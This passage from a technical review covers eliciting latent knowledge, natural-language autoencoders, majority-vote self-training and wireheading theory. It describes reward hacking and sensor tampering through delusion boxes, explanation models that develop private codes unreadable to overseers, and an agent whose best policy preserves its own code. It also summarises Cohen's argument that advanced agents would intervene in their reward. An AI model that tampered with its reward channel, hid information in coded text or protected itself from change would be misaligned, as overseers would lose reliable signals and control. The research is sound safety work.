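To fix this, Laurito and colleagues group similar pairs before subtracting the averages. They cluster pairs by the mean of each pair's two activations, because averaging should cancel whatever differs between the two texts, including their truth. If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", the average for "positive" texts in the "Banana" cluster is 1, and subtracting it leaves 0, which removes the misleading coordinate.

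| Accuracy on Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with clustering | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 85% |

The distractions were generally weaker than Farquhar and colleagues had reported, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the company result on any of three models. But clustering didn't make CCS less sensitive to prompts. On a set of true and false claims, accuracy was 66% with a plain prompt and 76% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. Clustering barely changed either figure. Clustering also can't separate what a model represents as true from what it represents a character as believing.

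Schouten and Bloem explain why CCS often succeeds. On five datasets where it works well, probes trained with only the confidence loss reached 81–100% accuracy, while those trained with only the consistency loss reached 60–70%. Consistency alone is easy to satisfy along a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because every output is then close to 0.5. The confidence loss favours directions with large variation, and in a well-constructed set of contrast pairs, truth is often one of them. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring inconsistency relative to the total variation along a direction, which turns the search into an eigenvalue problem with no random starting point. This method had similar accuracy to CCS.

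The accuracy of CCS depends heavily on the dataset. With Llama-2-7B, it averaged 100% on number comparisons but 54% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another. Schouten and Bloem attribute such failures to contrast pairs that don't isolate a single feature.

There is some evidence that salience, the prominence of a feature in the activations, increases with scale. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) found that unsupervised probes began to work at earlier layers in larger models of the same family, and suggests that the wanted feature becomes salient at earlier layers too. But the paper studies judgements of answer quality and doesn't test whether truth is more salient than a competing feature.

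Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such competition directly with Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. On political statements that had both a factual rating and a political leaning, most methods found the leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. They also tried training sets in which nearly all examples belonged to one class, and questions with no definite answer. No method, including probes trained on easier, labelled questions, was reliable on any of these challenges. Combining several probes helped only partly.

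Relying on salience can also fail completely. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt didn't state this preference, and a method that searches for mutually predictable labels did no better than random guessing. CCS and related methods can recover truth when it is the most prominent contrast in the data, but a user without labels has no dependable way to check whether it is.

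### Explaining activations in words

A probe answers one question about an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a language model to describe the whole activation. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. The verbalizer AV receives an activation h and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor AR reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimizes

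E‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is sampled from AV(h)

The verbalizer and the reconstructor are first trained on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller reconstruction error. A penalty discourages large changes to the verbalizer. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for perfect reconstruction. It rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the initial training to 0.6–0.8.

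The activation is a fixed target, but the meaning of the words is free. Suppose the verbalizer writes "London" whenever the activation encodes Paris, and "Paris" whenever it encodes London. A reconstructor that swaps the words back gets exactly the same score. In general, for any one-to-one rewriting π of the explanations,

AR(π⁻¹(π(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The initial summaries and the penalty make ordinary English more likely, but neither ensures the final statements are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the objective does not require an explanation to be readable or related to the activation's content. In some early runs without the initial summaries, the text became garbled while the score rose.

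NLA explanations can still be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The researchers recommend relying on themes, especially repeated ones, more than on individual details. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 replication, 64% of the Opus NLA's claims about themes were true of the text, compared with 24% of its claims about details.

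The replication tested how much the initial summaries matter by asking Claude to write false ones for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Initial summaries | Variance explained after training | True claims before reinforcement learning | True claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Another language model judged the claims. The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, and reinforcement learning made the normal one less truthful. This may be partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the end of the text reached 0.67.

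Reinforcement learning removed useless statements more easily than false ones. When the experimenters ended every initial summary with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of training. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping reconstruction, whereas a false statement can help if it varies with the activation.

### Claims that the score does not check

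Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested explanations from a published NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring how far the reconstruction score fell. The original explanations scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For only about 2% of 1,517 claims did the change lower the score by more than 0.05. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

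The reconstruction score depended mainly on the explanation's general subject. Paraphrasing the explanation reduced the score only to 0.75, but hiding the content words reduced it to 0.04. Probes could recover few specific facts from the activations, so the verbalizer probably had little to base its details on. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected reconstruction raised the reward, but an independent check found no increase in the share of such claims.

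A second failure appeared in small models trained on artificial stories, where Dingeto knew every fact exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation scored 0.94.

| Word in the explanation | Correct word | Drop in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

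The reconstructor relied on three false words and hardly used the true one. "Paint" describes an event that came after the point where Dingeto recorded the activation, so the activation could not have contained the correct word. The verbalizer encoded other information in that slot.

Dingeto calls such wording a private code, and it developed in all five runs of standard training. With a reconstructor trained separately, without seeing the pair's explanations, the share of coded words that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. The false words therefore had a meaning that only the jointly trained pair shared.

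Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their larger NLAs by paraphrasing explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, which is good evidence against codes hidden in word order or the choice between synonyms. It is weaker evidence against the kind of code in the table, because translating "mirror" into French preserves its meaning. A separately trained reconstructor would be a better test.

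### Training activations toward their own reconstruction

Training the language model as well can make its activations easier to reconstruct, but it again allows the reconstruction target to change. Suppose an activation is (a, b) and the reconstruction recovers only the first number, giving (a, 0). The squared error is b², and the model can reduce it to zero by setting b to 0 in every activation, which erases the information the reconstruction failed to recover.

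Dingeto observed this loss at every training strength tested. Newly trained probes could not recover the missing content, so it had not moved to another direction. The model did not get worse at predicting text, so ordinary language-modelling results would not have revealed the damage.

Drift looks similar to someone using an old probe, but the information survives. As a language model continues to train, its activations can change coordinates while a fixed probe keeps reading the old ones. In Dingeto's experiments, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Running the same texts through the old and new versions of a model gives pairs of activations, from which one can fit a map

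h_old ≈ A h_new + c

with a matrix A and a vector c. About 7,000 pairs, without any labels, were enough to restore the probes in all nine cases tested, six of which compared separately trained models. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. No such map can restore content that self-reconstruction has removed.

### Training on external targets

Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, trains the language model to keep chosen facts readable. Small linear heads predict those facts from an activation h while the model learns. The total loss is

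L_text + w L_head(h, y)

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, y is the correct fact and w is a weight. In the artificial stories, y is a detail such as the place or the object. For real text, it records which words occur nearby.

The target y comes from the data, so the model can't lower the head's loss by simplifying it, as it can with its own reconstruction. The heads train alongside the model, so they follow changes in its coordinates. They also read the activation directly, without an intermediate explanation where a private code could form.

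On the artificial stories, newly trained probes then read all the chosen facts correctly in all five runs, and text prediction barely worsened. Explanations from new NLAs trained on these models gave the facts correctly nearly every time and used no private codes. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The share of true words in the explanations rose from 6% to 44%, but many words that affected the reconstruction were still false. An external target for the activation doesn't require the verbalizer's description of it to be true.

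The targets also need careful design. When the heads were trained to detect 512 mostly rare words, they could get a low loss by always predicting "absent", and new probes found nothing readable. Giving rare positive examples more weight fixed this, but with 512 targets, prediction of ordinary text became noticeably worse. With 64 words, the effect on text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero.

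The benefit lasts only while training includes the head loss. After Dingeto removed the heads, accuracy at identifying one of 64 words fell from 99% to 32% within 250 steps. Applying the head loss at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89%. The method shows only what an activation stores, and a model may make little use of a fact that is easy to read from its activations. In Dingeto's test, replacing the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

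## Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

Contrast-consistent search looks for agreement in a language model's hidden activations without changing the model, while other methods train the model to agree with itself. Their target is the model's own distribution of answers, meaning how often it gives each answer when asked the same question many times. Training changes this distribution, and therefore the target, without ever comparing the answers with the facts.

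Developers use these methods when a question has no known answer or when checking answers would cost too much. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available sources of reward and warns that feedback becomes more open to correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence.

### Rewards from votes and from confidence

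Ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics compares each final answer with a known solution. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a majority vote instead:

1. Sample a group of responses to each question, typically 16 to 64.
2. Treat the most common final answer as correct.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response that ends in that answer and 0 to the others.
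4. Update the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely, then repeat with new samples.

Because the method doesn't need solutions, a developer can train the model on the same questions it has to answer. If all responses to a question agree, none has an above-average reward, and the question stops affecting the update.

Confidence rewards use the model's token probabilities instead of a vote. One kind rewards low entropy, which means the model gives nearly all its probability to a few possible next tokens. Another, called self-certainty, measures how far the token probabilities are from an even spread.

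*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward for agreement within a single solution. The reward is based on whether each intermediate step already makes the solution's own final answer more likely than the answers from other attempts. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this held for 82% of the steps in correct solutions and 24% in incorrect ones. Yet a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this reward scored 68.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, which is two problems more than the 67.8% for majority voting.

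### How a vote reinforces itself

Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer with probability 0.5, the right answer with probability 0.3, and other answers with a total probability of 0.2. The wrong answer usually wins the vote. In each round, training multiplies the winner's probability by e ≈ 2.718 and rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. This update is the exact optimum if training maximizes the reward minus the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution has moved from the old one.

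| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If the right answer had started with 0.5, the same rule would have raised it to 0.95. Voting can therefore improve accuracy even if the majority answer to every question stays the same. Suppose the majority is right on 70% of questions, and the leading answer always has probability 0.5. On the remaining questions, the right answer has probability 0.3. A single response is then correct 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 44% of the time. After many rounds, this accuracy approaches 70%. But on the other 30% of questions, the right answer's probability has fallen almost to zero, so drawing more samples is no longer likely to find it.

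Zhang and colleagues prove that this process drives the majority answer's probability to 1, whether or not the answer is correct. They assume a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and a negligible penalty for moving away from the original model. Let p be the probability of the majority answer, π the list of all answer probabilities, and u a list with 1 for the majority answer and 0 elsewhere. Gradient ascent in very small steps then gives

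d(log p)/dt = p‖u − π‖² ≥ p(1 − p)²

The right-hand side is positive until p reaches 1, so p cannot level off before then. The published proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that log p keeps rising and stays below 0. The proof also assumes that the most probable answer wins every vote. With 32 samples, the wrong answer in the example would win about 90% of the first votes, so the right answer could become more probable at first, but this becomes less likely as the wrong answer's lead grows.

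### Gains followed by collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested majority voting on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model. They trained it on three sets of problems and measured its accuracy on three other competition sets. With majority voting, peak accuracy was roughly double the original for each training set. For two of the training sets, it matched the peak from training with true answers.

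On DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, and then fell sharply. The majority-vote reward jumped at the same time, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen an improvement. After this collapse, the model produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

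The tabular proof doesn't predict this because it treats each question separately, so each keeps its own majority answer. In a real model, all questions share the same parameters, and giving the same answer to every question also earns the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this policy is therefore optimal for the training objective. It is the counterpart of the constant encoder, which brings the latent prediction loss to zero.

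Models trained with confidence rewards collapse differently from those trained with majority voting. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that confidence rewards concentrate the model's probability on a small set of tokens, and that after a collapse on mathematics problems the model also gets worse at programming and general knowledge. Majority voting left performance on those tasks about the same, probably because the model had learned to insert a fixed answer at the end while most of its reasoning stayed intact.

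Agreement can also stop being informative without a visible collapse. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 and on problems from two American mathematics competitions, AMC and the more difficult AIME 2024. On the 30 AIME problems, the share of responses giving the most common answer rose much faster when the reward came from majority voting than when it came from true answers. Accuracy levelled off once this share neared its maximum, around step 125.

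| Problems | Accuracy before training | After training on majority votes | After training on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

Accuracy on AIME rose with voting, but far less than agreement did. The last column is only an upper limit on skill, because there the model trained on the answers to the test problems. The gap between the last two columns shrinks from 41 points to 10 as initial accuracy rises, as one would expect if voting works best when the model is already often right.

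### Why wrong votes can cancel out

TTRL raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. This could not have happened if training only moved the model's answers to each question toward the initial majority answer for that question. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the gain by looking at whole batches of questions.

Each training step combines the gradients from many questions into a single update to the shared parameters. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own question. Wrong labels matter only if many of them push the parameters in the same direction.

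Suppose a batch has B questions and the majority is wrong on a fraction ε of them. Let R be the size of the part of the update that points away from the direction true answers would give, divided by the size of the true-answer update. Then

R² = ε (s_e²/s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

s_g is the typical size of a question's gradient under true answers, and s_e is the typical size of the error that a wrong label adds to it. The alignment ρ_g measures how closely the gradients of different questions point in the same direction, and ρ_e measures the same for the errors. Random directions have an alignment of 0.

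The table uses ε = 0.3, s_e = s_g and ρ_g = 0.02. This value of ρ_g is close to the alignment that Wilson and colleagues measured on questions where the majority answer was correct.

| Questions per batch | R with unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | R with related errors (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

Even though 30% of the labels are wrong, unrelated errors largely cancel in a large batch. A larger batch can't remove related errors, because they add up as fast as the useful signal does.

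On Qwen3-4B, the measured alignment of majority-vote errors was at most 0.0006, about the same as for a completely random reward. Wilson and colleagues then measured the cosine between the expected updates from votes and from true answers on five models. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correction for sampling noise, it was between 0.997 and 1.013 (noise can push the estimate slightly above 1). In one training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

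To separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their direction, they corrupted true labels on responses from a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, and compared the result with other rewards.

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, flipped for the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses | 20.4% | 0.287 |
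| The same rule, applied to more responses | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Self-certainty | Not applicable | 0.902 |
| Response length alone | Not applicable | −0.415 |

Random flips left the direction unchanged, but the same number of flips based on length nearly destroyed it. The confidence reward fell short because it favours the same kind of response on every question.

Training also improved the model's answers to new questions. Before training, its majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, its majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would change.

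These results make a good case that a wrong vote often does little harm, but they don't show that voting can replace true answers. After 20 steps, majority accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with true answers. Across nine successive updates, errors accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The training runs were also far shorter than the 400 to 600 steps after which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall.

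The comparison of directions also leaves out questions on which all 16 responses were right or all were wrong (92 of 256 in one batch), because rewards based on the true answers produce no update there to compare with. If all the responses are wrong but differ from each other, a vote still rewards one of the wrong answers. Such questions are common in a set as hard as AIME, where Qwen2.5-7B started at 7.5% accuracy.

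### Keeping the right answer in play

Developers often try to prevent collapse by encouraging exploration, for example with a bonus for rare answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how strong this encouragement has to be. They consider one question with n possible answers. The reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a second term of strength c pulls all the answers toward equal probability. The outcome depends on c:

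- Below 1/n, training almost always ends with one answer far ahead, and it is the answer that led at the start.
- Above n/(4(n − 1)), all answers end up equally likely.
- Between these values, either outcome can occur, depending on the initial probabilities.

For ten answers, the boundaries for c are 0.1 and 0.278. When one answer stays ahead, its final probability M satisfies M(1 − M) = c(n − 1)/n, and the other answers share the rest equally. Suppose a wrong answer starts with half the probability and the other nine split the rest equally. With c = 0.05, the wrong answer ends at 95% and the right one at 0.5%, so 64 samples have about a 29% chance of including the right answer. With c = 0.2, the wrong answer ends at 76% and the right one at 2.6%, which raises that chance to about 82%.

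Stronger exploration thus keeps the right answer available, but Hwang and Hwang prove that exploration that treats all answers alike can't move the right answer into the lead. Two equally likely answers would receive identical updates and stay equally likely. An answer that starts out less likely than another would have to become equally likely before it could overtake it, so it never does. A large enough c makes all answers equally likely, which only ties the right answer with the wrong ones.

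In a test on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and raised the share of problems with at least one correct response among 32. It also lowered the accuracy of a single response, because the model no longer concentrated on its majority answer. The extra correct responses are useful only if there is a way to recognize them.

The theorem is consistent with the 13 corrected majorities that Wilson and colleagues found, because it covers one question in isolation and those corrections came from training on other questions. Exploration provides no information about which answer is right.

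### Conditions that favour self-training

Voting is most useful when the most common answer is usually right and the remaining errors are mostly unrelated. Wilson and colleagues expect it to fail on widely shared misconceptions, where many questions lead to the same mistake. They also expect problems when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, because errors on those questions can then accumulate.

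When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it didn't collapse in three passes through the data, and its accuracy was comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. They could choose the easy questions without labels by picking those on which the model's answers agreed most. This works only if answers with high agreement tend to be right, and it would also select questions to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

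Training on very small sets of questions is stable for another reason. On the 30 AIME problems, the model soon gave the same answer almost every time it tried a given problem. With so little disagreement between its answers, the updates stopped before it could learn to give the same answer to every problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports that small datasets prevent collapse. The lack of disagreement also stops the model from improving.

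Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, so checking the model against true answers for 1% of DAPO was enough to stop training close to the best point. Another option is to take all the votes from the original model and never update them. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, this stabilized training and gave about the same accuracy as fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed labels, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced much less of the update that true answers would give. Fixed labels stop the model from changing its own training target, but they may slow learning.

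### Checks by outside tools

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use this to correct the vote. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and an interpreter runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's final answer, that solution gets extra votes, for example five instead of one.

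Suppose five of ten responses give the same wrong answer, three give the right answer and two give other answers. Each response the check approves counts as five votes, and each of the others counts as one. If the check approves two of the right responses and one of the wrong ones, the right answer wins by 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 votes to 5 + 4 = 9. If it also approves a second wrong response, the wrong answer wins by 13 to 11. The check can make mistakes, but it has to favour right answers strongly enough to overcome the wrong answer's initial lead.

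For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 15.8% with ordinary TTRL and 20.8% with the weighted vote. The gains were smaller on AMC (48.9% to 50.9%) and MATH-500 (73.0% to 74.6%). The weighted vote scored higher in all 15 combinations of model and test, although many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Accuracy on AIME fell to 18.3% when the second model judged the solutions without code execution.

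The effect was much larger on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the model has to work out who is who. The model's accuracy started at 52.1%. Majority voting lowered it to 48.6%, while checking the answers with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. The logic solver could test a proposed answer directly against the statements in the puzzle, whereas a Python program based on a solution may catch an arithmetic slip but can repeat the solution's misreading of the question.

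The tool also has to affect the reward. When Liao and colleagues let the model run code while solving problems but still rewarded the majority answer, accuracy could fall below that of ordinary TTRL. They attribute this to errors in the code, which the vote then reinforced. A weak verifier can also make the results worse. With one of only half a billion parameters, the weighted vote became less stable than an ordinary one.

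## Agents whose goals refer to their own inputs or models

A language model trained on majority votes can affect its reward only through its answers. An agent that acts in the world may also be able to reach the equipment that measures its success. If its goal is a high sensor reading, it can raise the reading by changing either what the sensor measures or the sensor itself. Changing the sensor is called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which rats neglected eating to press a bar that sent current into their brains' reward centres.

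### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) analyses this possibility for an idealized agent. The agent considers every computable environment that fits its history h of actions and observations, and picks the action with the highest expected future utility. A utility function u(h) scores each history.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents with different utility functions in an environment that has two parts. An inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, and a "delusion box" turns it into the observation o = d(oᵉ) that the agent receives. The agent writes the program d as part of each action, so it can make itself see anything.

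| Agent | What earns utility | Use of the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Sets the reward to its maximum, 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
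| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ its average reward without the box. Trying to use the box earns at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Not using it earns at most P r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the full reward in a world without a box. The first amount is larger when

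P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For r̄ = 0.5, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 0.67, and exploration can bring P close to 1.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence, because its utility halves with every step of delay. If the box can satisfy its goal in three observations and reaching the goal without the box takes ten actions, the box is worth trying once P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent arrives at the same solution as a collapsed encoder, but by changing its observations instead of how it encodes them.

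The knowledge-seeking agent learns nothing from observations it has programmed itself, so the delusion box can't satisfy its goal. Ring and Orseau conclude that this design may suit a general AI best. But most designers want an agent to do a particular job, and gathering knowledge is only one such job.

Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not fully prove them. Their reinforcement-learning agent has no false beliefs. It knows that the box produces its reward, and it can leave the rest of each observation intact. The problem is that its goal refers to the reward reading. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do stop observing the world, because they have to replace the observations themselves.

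A deluded agent may also remain active. In a second set-up, the environment can overwrite the agent's program. The reinforcement-learning agent can give itself full reward as long as its program remains intact. In the special case that Ring and Orseau analyse, its best behaviour is therefore the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

### A utility function over the learned model

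Hibbard (2011) replied in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent's goal should refer to its model of the environment. Hibbard's example is a dog owner who believes the dogs, out of sight and silent, are resting in the kitchen. The owner cares about the dogs' condition but has to infer it, and so has a reason to avoid anything that would make the inference less accurate.

The utility function takes two steps.

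1. Infer a model from the history. The agent picks the program q₀ that maximizes P(h | q) ρ(q), where P(h | q) is the probability that program q produces the observations in h, given the agent's actions. The prior ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|) favours short programs.
2. Compute utility over the model's internal states. A sequence of these states, z, may include variables the agent never observes. The utility of the history is

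u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) u_q₀(h, z)

The function u_q₀ scores each possible sequence, and the sum weights the scores by probability.

One of Hibbard's two examples has a variable s that is either on or off. The environment sets s at random every fourth step and leaves it alone in between. At each step the agent guesses the next value of s, and a correct guess is worth 1. The agent normally observes s, but it can switch on a delusion box and see a value c of its own choosing instead. Writing a for the guess made one step earlier, the formula has two terms:

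u(h) = P(s = on | h, q₀) × [a = on] + P(s = off | h, q₀) × [a = off]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. With the box off, the agent guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, its observations carry no information about s. After the next random setting, both probabilities and the utility are 0.5, whatever the agent guesses.

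If the designer had instead rewarded guesses that match the observation, the agent could set c equal to its last guess and score 1 at every step.

| What the guess has to match | Average utility, box off | Average utility, box always on |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable s in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent with the model-based function can still use the box some of the time. After each random setting, s can't change for three steps, so the agent could look once every four steps, leave the box on in between, and still average 0.875. The function penalizes only delusions that hide something the agent needs to know. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation.

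The two examples aren't a general proof, as Hibbard acknowledges. The approach also needs some prior knowledge of the environment. The designer writes the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the goal can't name a variable in that model. It starts instead as a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", which the agent has to match to something in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

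Hibbard points out in his later book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the agent's utility function depends on the whole history, because the agent infers its model from that history. New evidence can therefore change how the agent scores past events. For example, an agent that discovers that a sensor is faulty would revise its view of how well it has been doing.

The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but argues that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. This is a fair answer for errors that soon cause obvious trouble, but not for a model that works well in general and is wrong about the one variable the goal refers to.

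### Specifying the goal by hand

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) agree that an agent of Hibbard's kind has no reason to wirehead. But they note that in practice a designer has to write the utility function by hand in terms of the agent's internal states, and may be unable to interpret those states if the agent uses a neural network.

A utility function over states also doesn't guarantee safety, because the sensor is part of the state. Everitt and Hutter divide the state into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, tampering with a sensor can't raise it. But a utility function over the whole state could return the reward that the sensor would report, and an agent that maximizes it would still tamper with the sensor. The designer must therefore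 be able to tell which internal variables describe the chessboard and which describe the sensors.

Alternatively, the agent can learn the utility function from rewards, but it could then tamper with the evidence. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess agent is unsure which of two goals it has.

| Outcome | Value if the goal is to win (probability 2/3) | Value if the goal is to lose (probability 1/3) |
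|---|---|---|
| Neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| The agent loses | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the goal of losing would give that reward after a loss, so the probability the agent assigns to that goal rises from 1/3 to 1. It now values the loss at 1 and a neutral position at 0. An agent that foresees this will choose to lose. Its reasoning follows the rules of probability, except that it treats a sensor reading it set itself as genuine evidence.

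Everitt and Hutter's remedy allows an action only if the agent would then expect each reward with the same probability as its current beliefs about the goal imply. Under those beliefs, the probability of a reward of 1 after a loss is 1/3. With the altered sensor, the agent expects that reward with certainty, so the rule forbids altering the sensor. They prove that the agent values the outcomes of permitted actions by its current beliefs about the goal. Losing is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

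In a small simulation with 20 states, an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported the maximum reward. The restricted agent chose only permitted actions, which under most settings involved no delusion. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the agent's two sets of beliefs, about rewards and about goals, to agree whenever the sensors are accurate. In the simulation, two states known to be free of delusion were enough to make these beliefs agree, but Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this for realistic agents.

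### A message about the goal and what it refers to

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that the difficulty applies generally to agents that learn their goal from observations. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen gives the example of a magic box whose screen correctly shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera films the screen, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward.

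At least two models explain the rewards. In the distal model, reward equals the number on the box. In the proximal model, it equals the number that reaches the camera. The two make the same predictions until something comes between the box and the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.4, but the agent receives 1, as the proximal model predicts.

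The experiment refutes the distal model, which the designers wanted the agent to learn. Every message about the goal has to arrive through some physical channel, so no experiment can refute a model in which the channel itself is the goal. If the designers had a guard lower the reward whenever a card appeared, the agent could conclude that reward depends on what the guard enters into the computer.

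Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* lists the paper's six assumptions and discusses when each might fail.

| Assumption about a sufficiently advanced agent | When it might fail |
|---|---|
| It generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human | The agent never asks where reward comes from, because reward is not what it pursues |
| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally | The agent is deliberately pessimistic about the unfamiliar, or stays close to human behaviour |
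| It has no large built-in bias against the proximal model | It has only ever seen chessboards, so a model of the computer behind them would be far more complicated |
| It can test the two models against each other at a small cost | It cares only about the near future, or has stopped learning |
| What no theoretical argument rules out is probably possible for it, if it has enough kinds of action | It works in a sealed room together with its human operator |
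| It can beat a weaker agent in a game that can be won | It isn't yet advanced enough |

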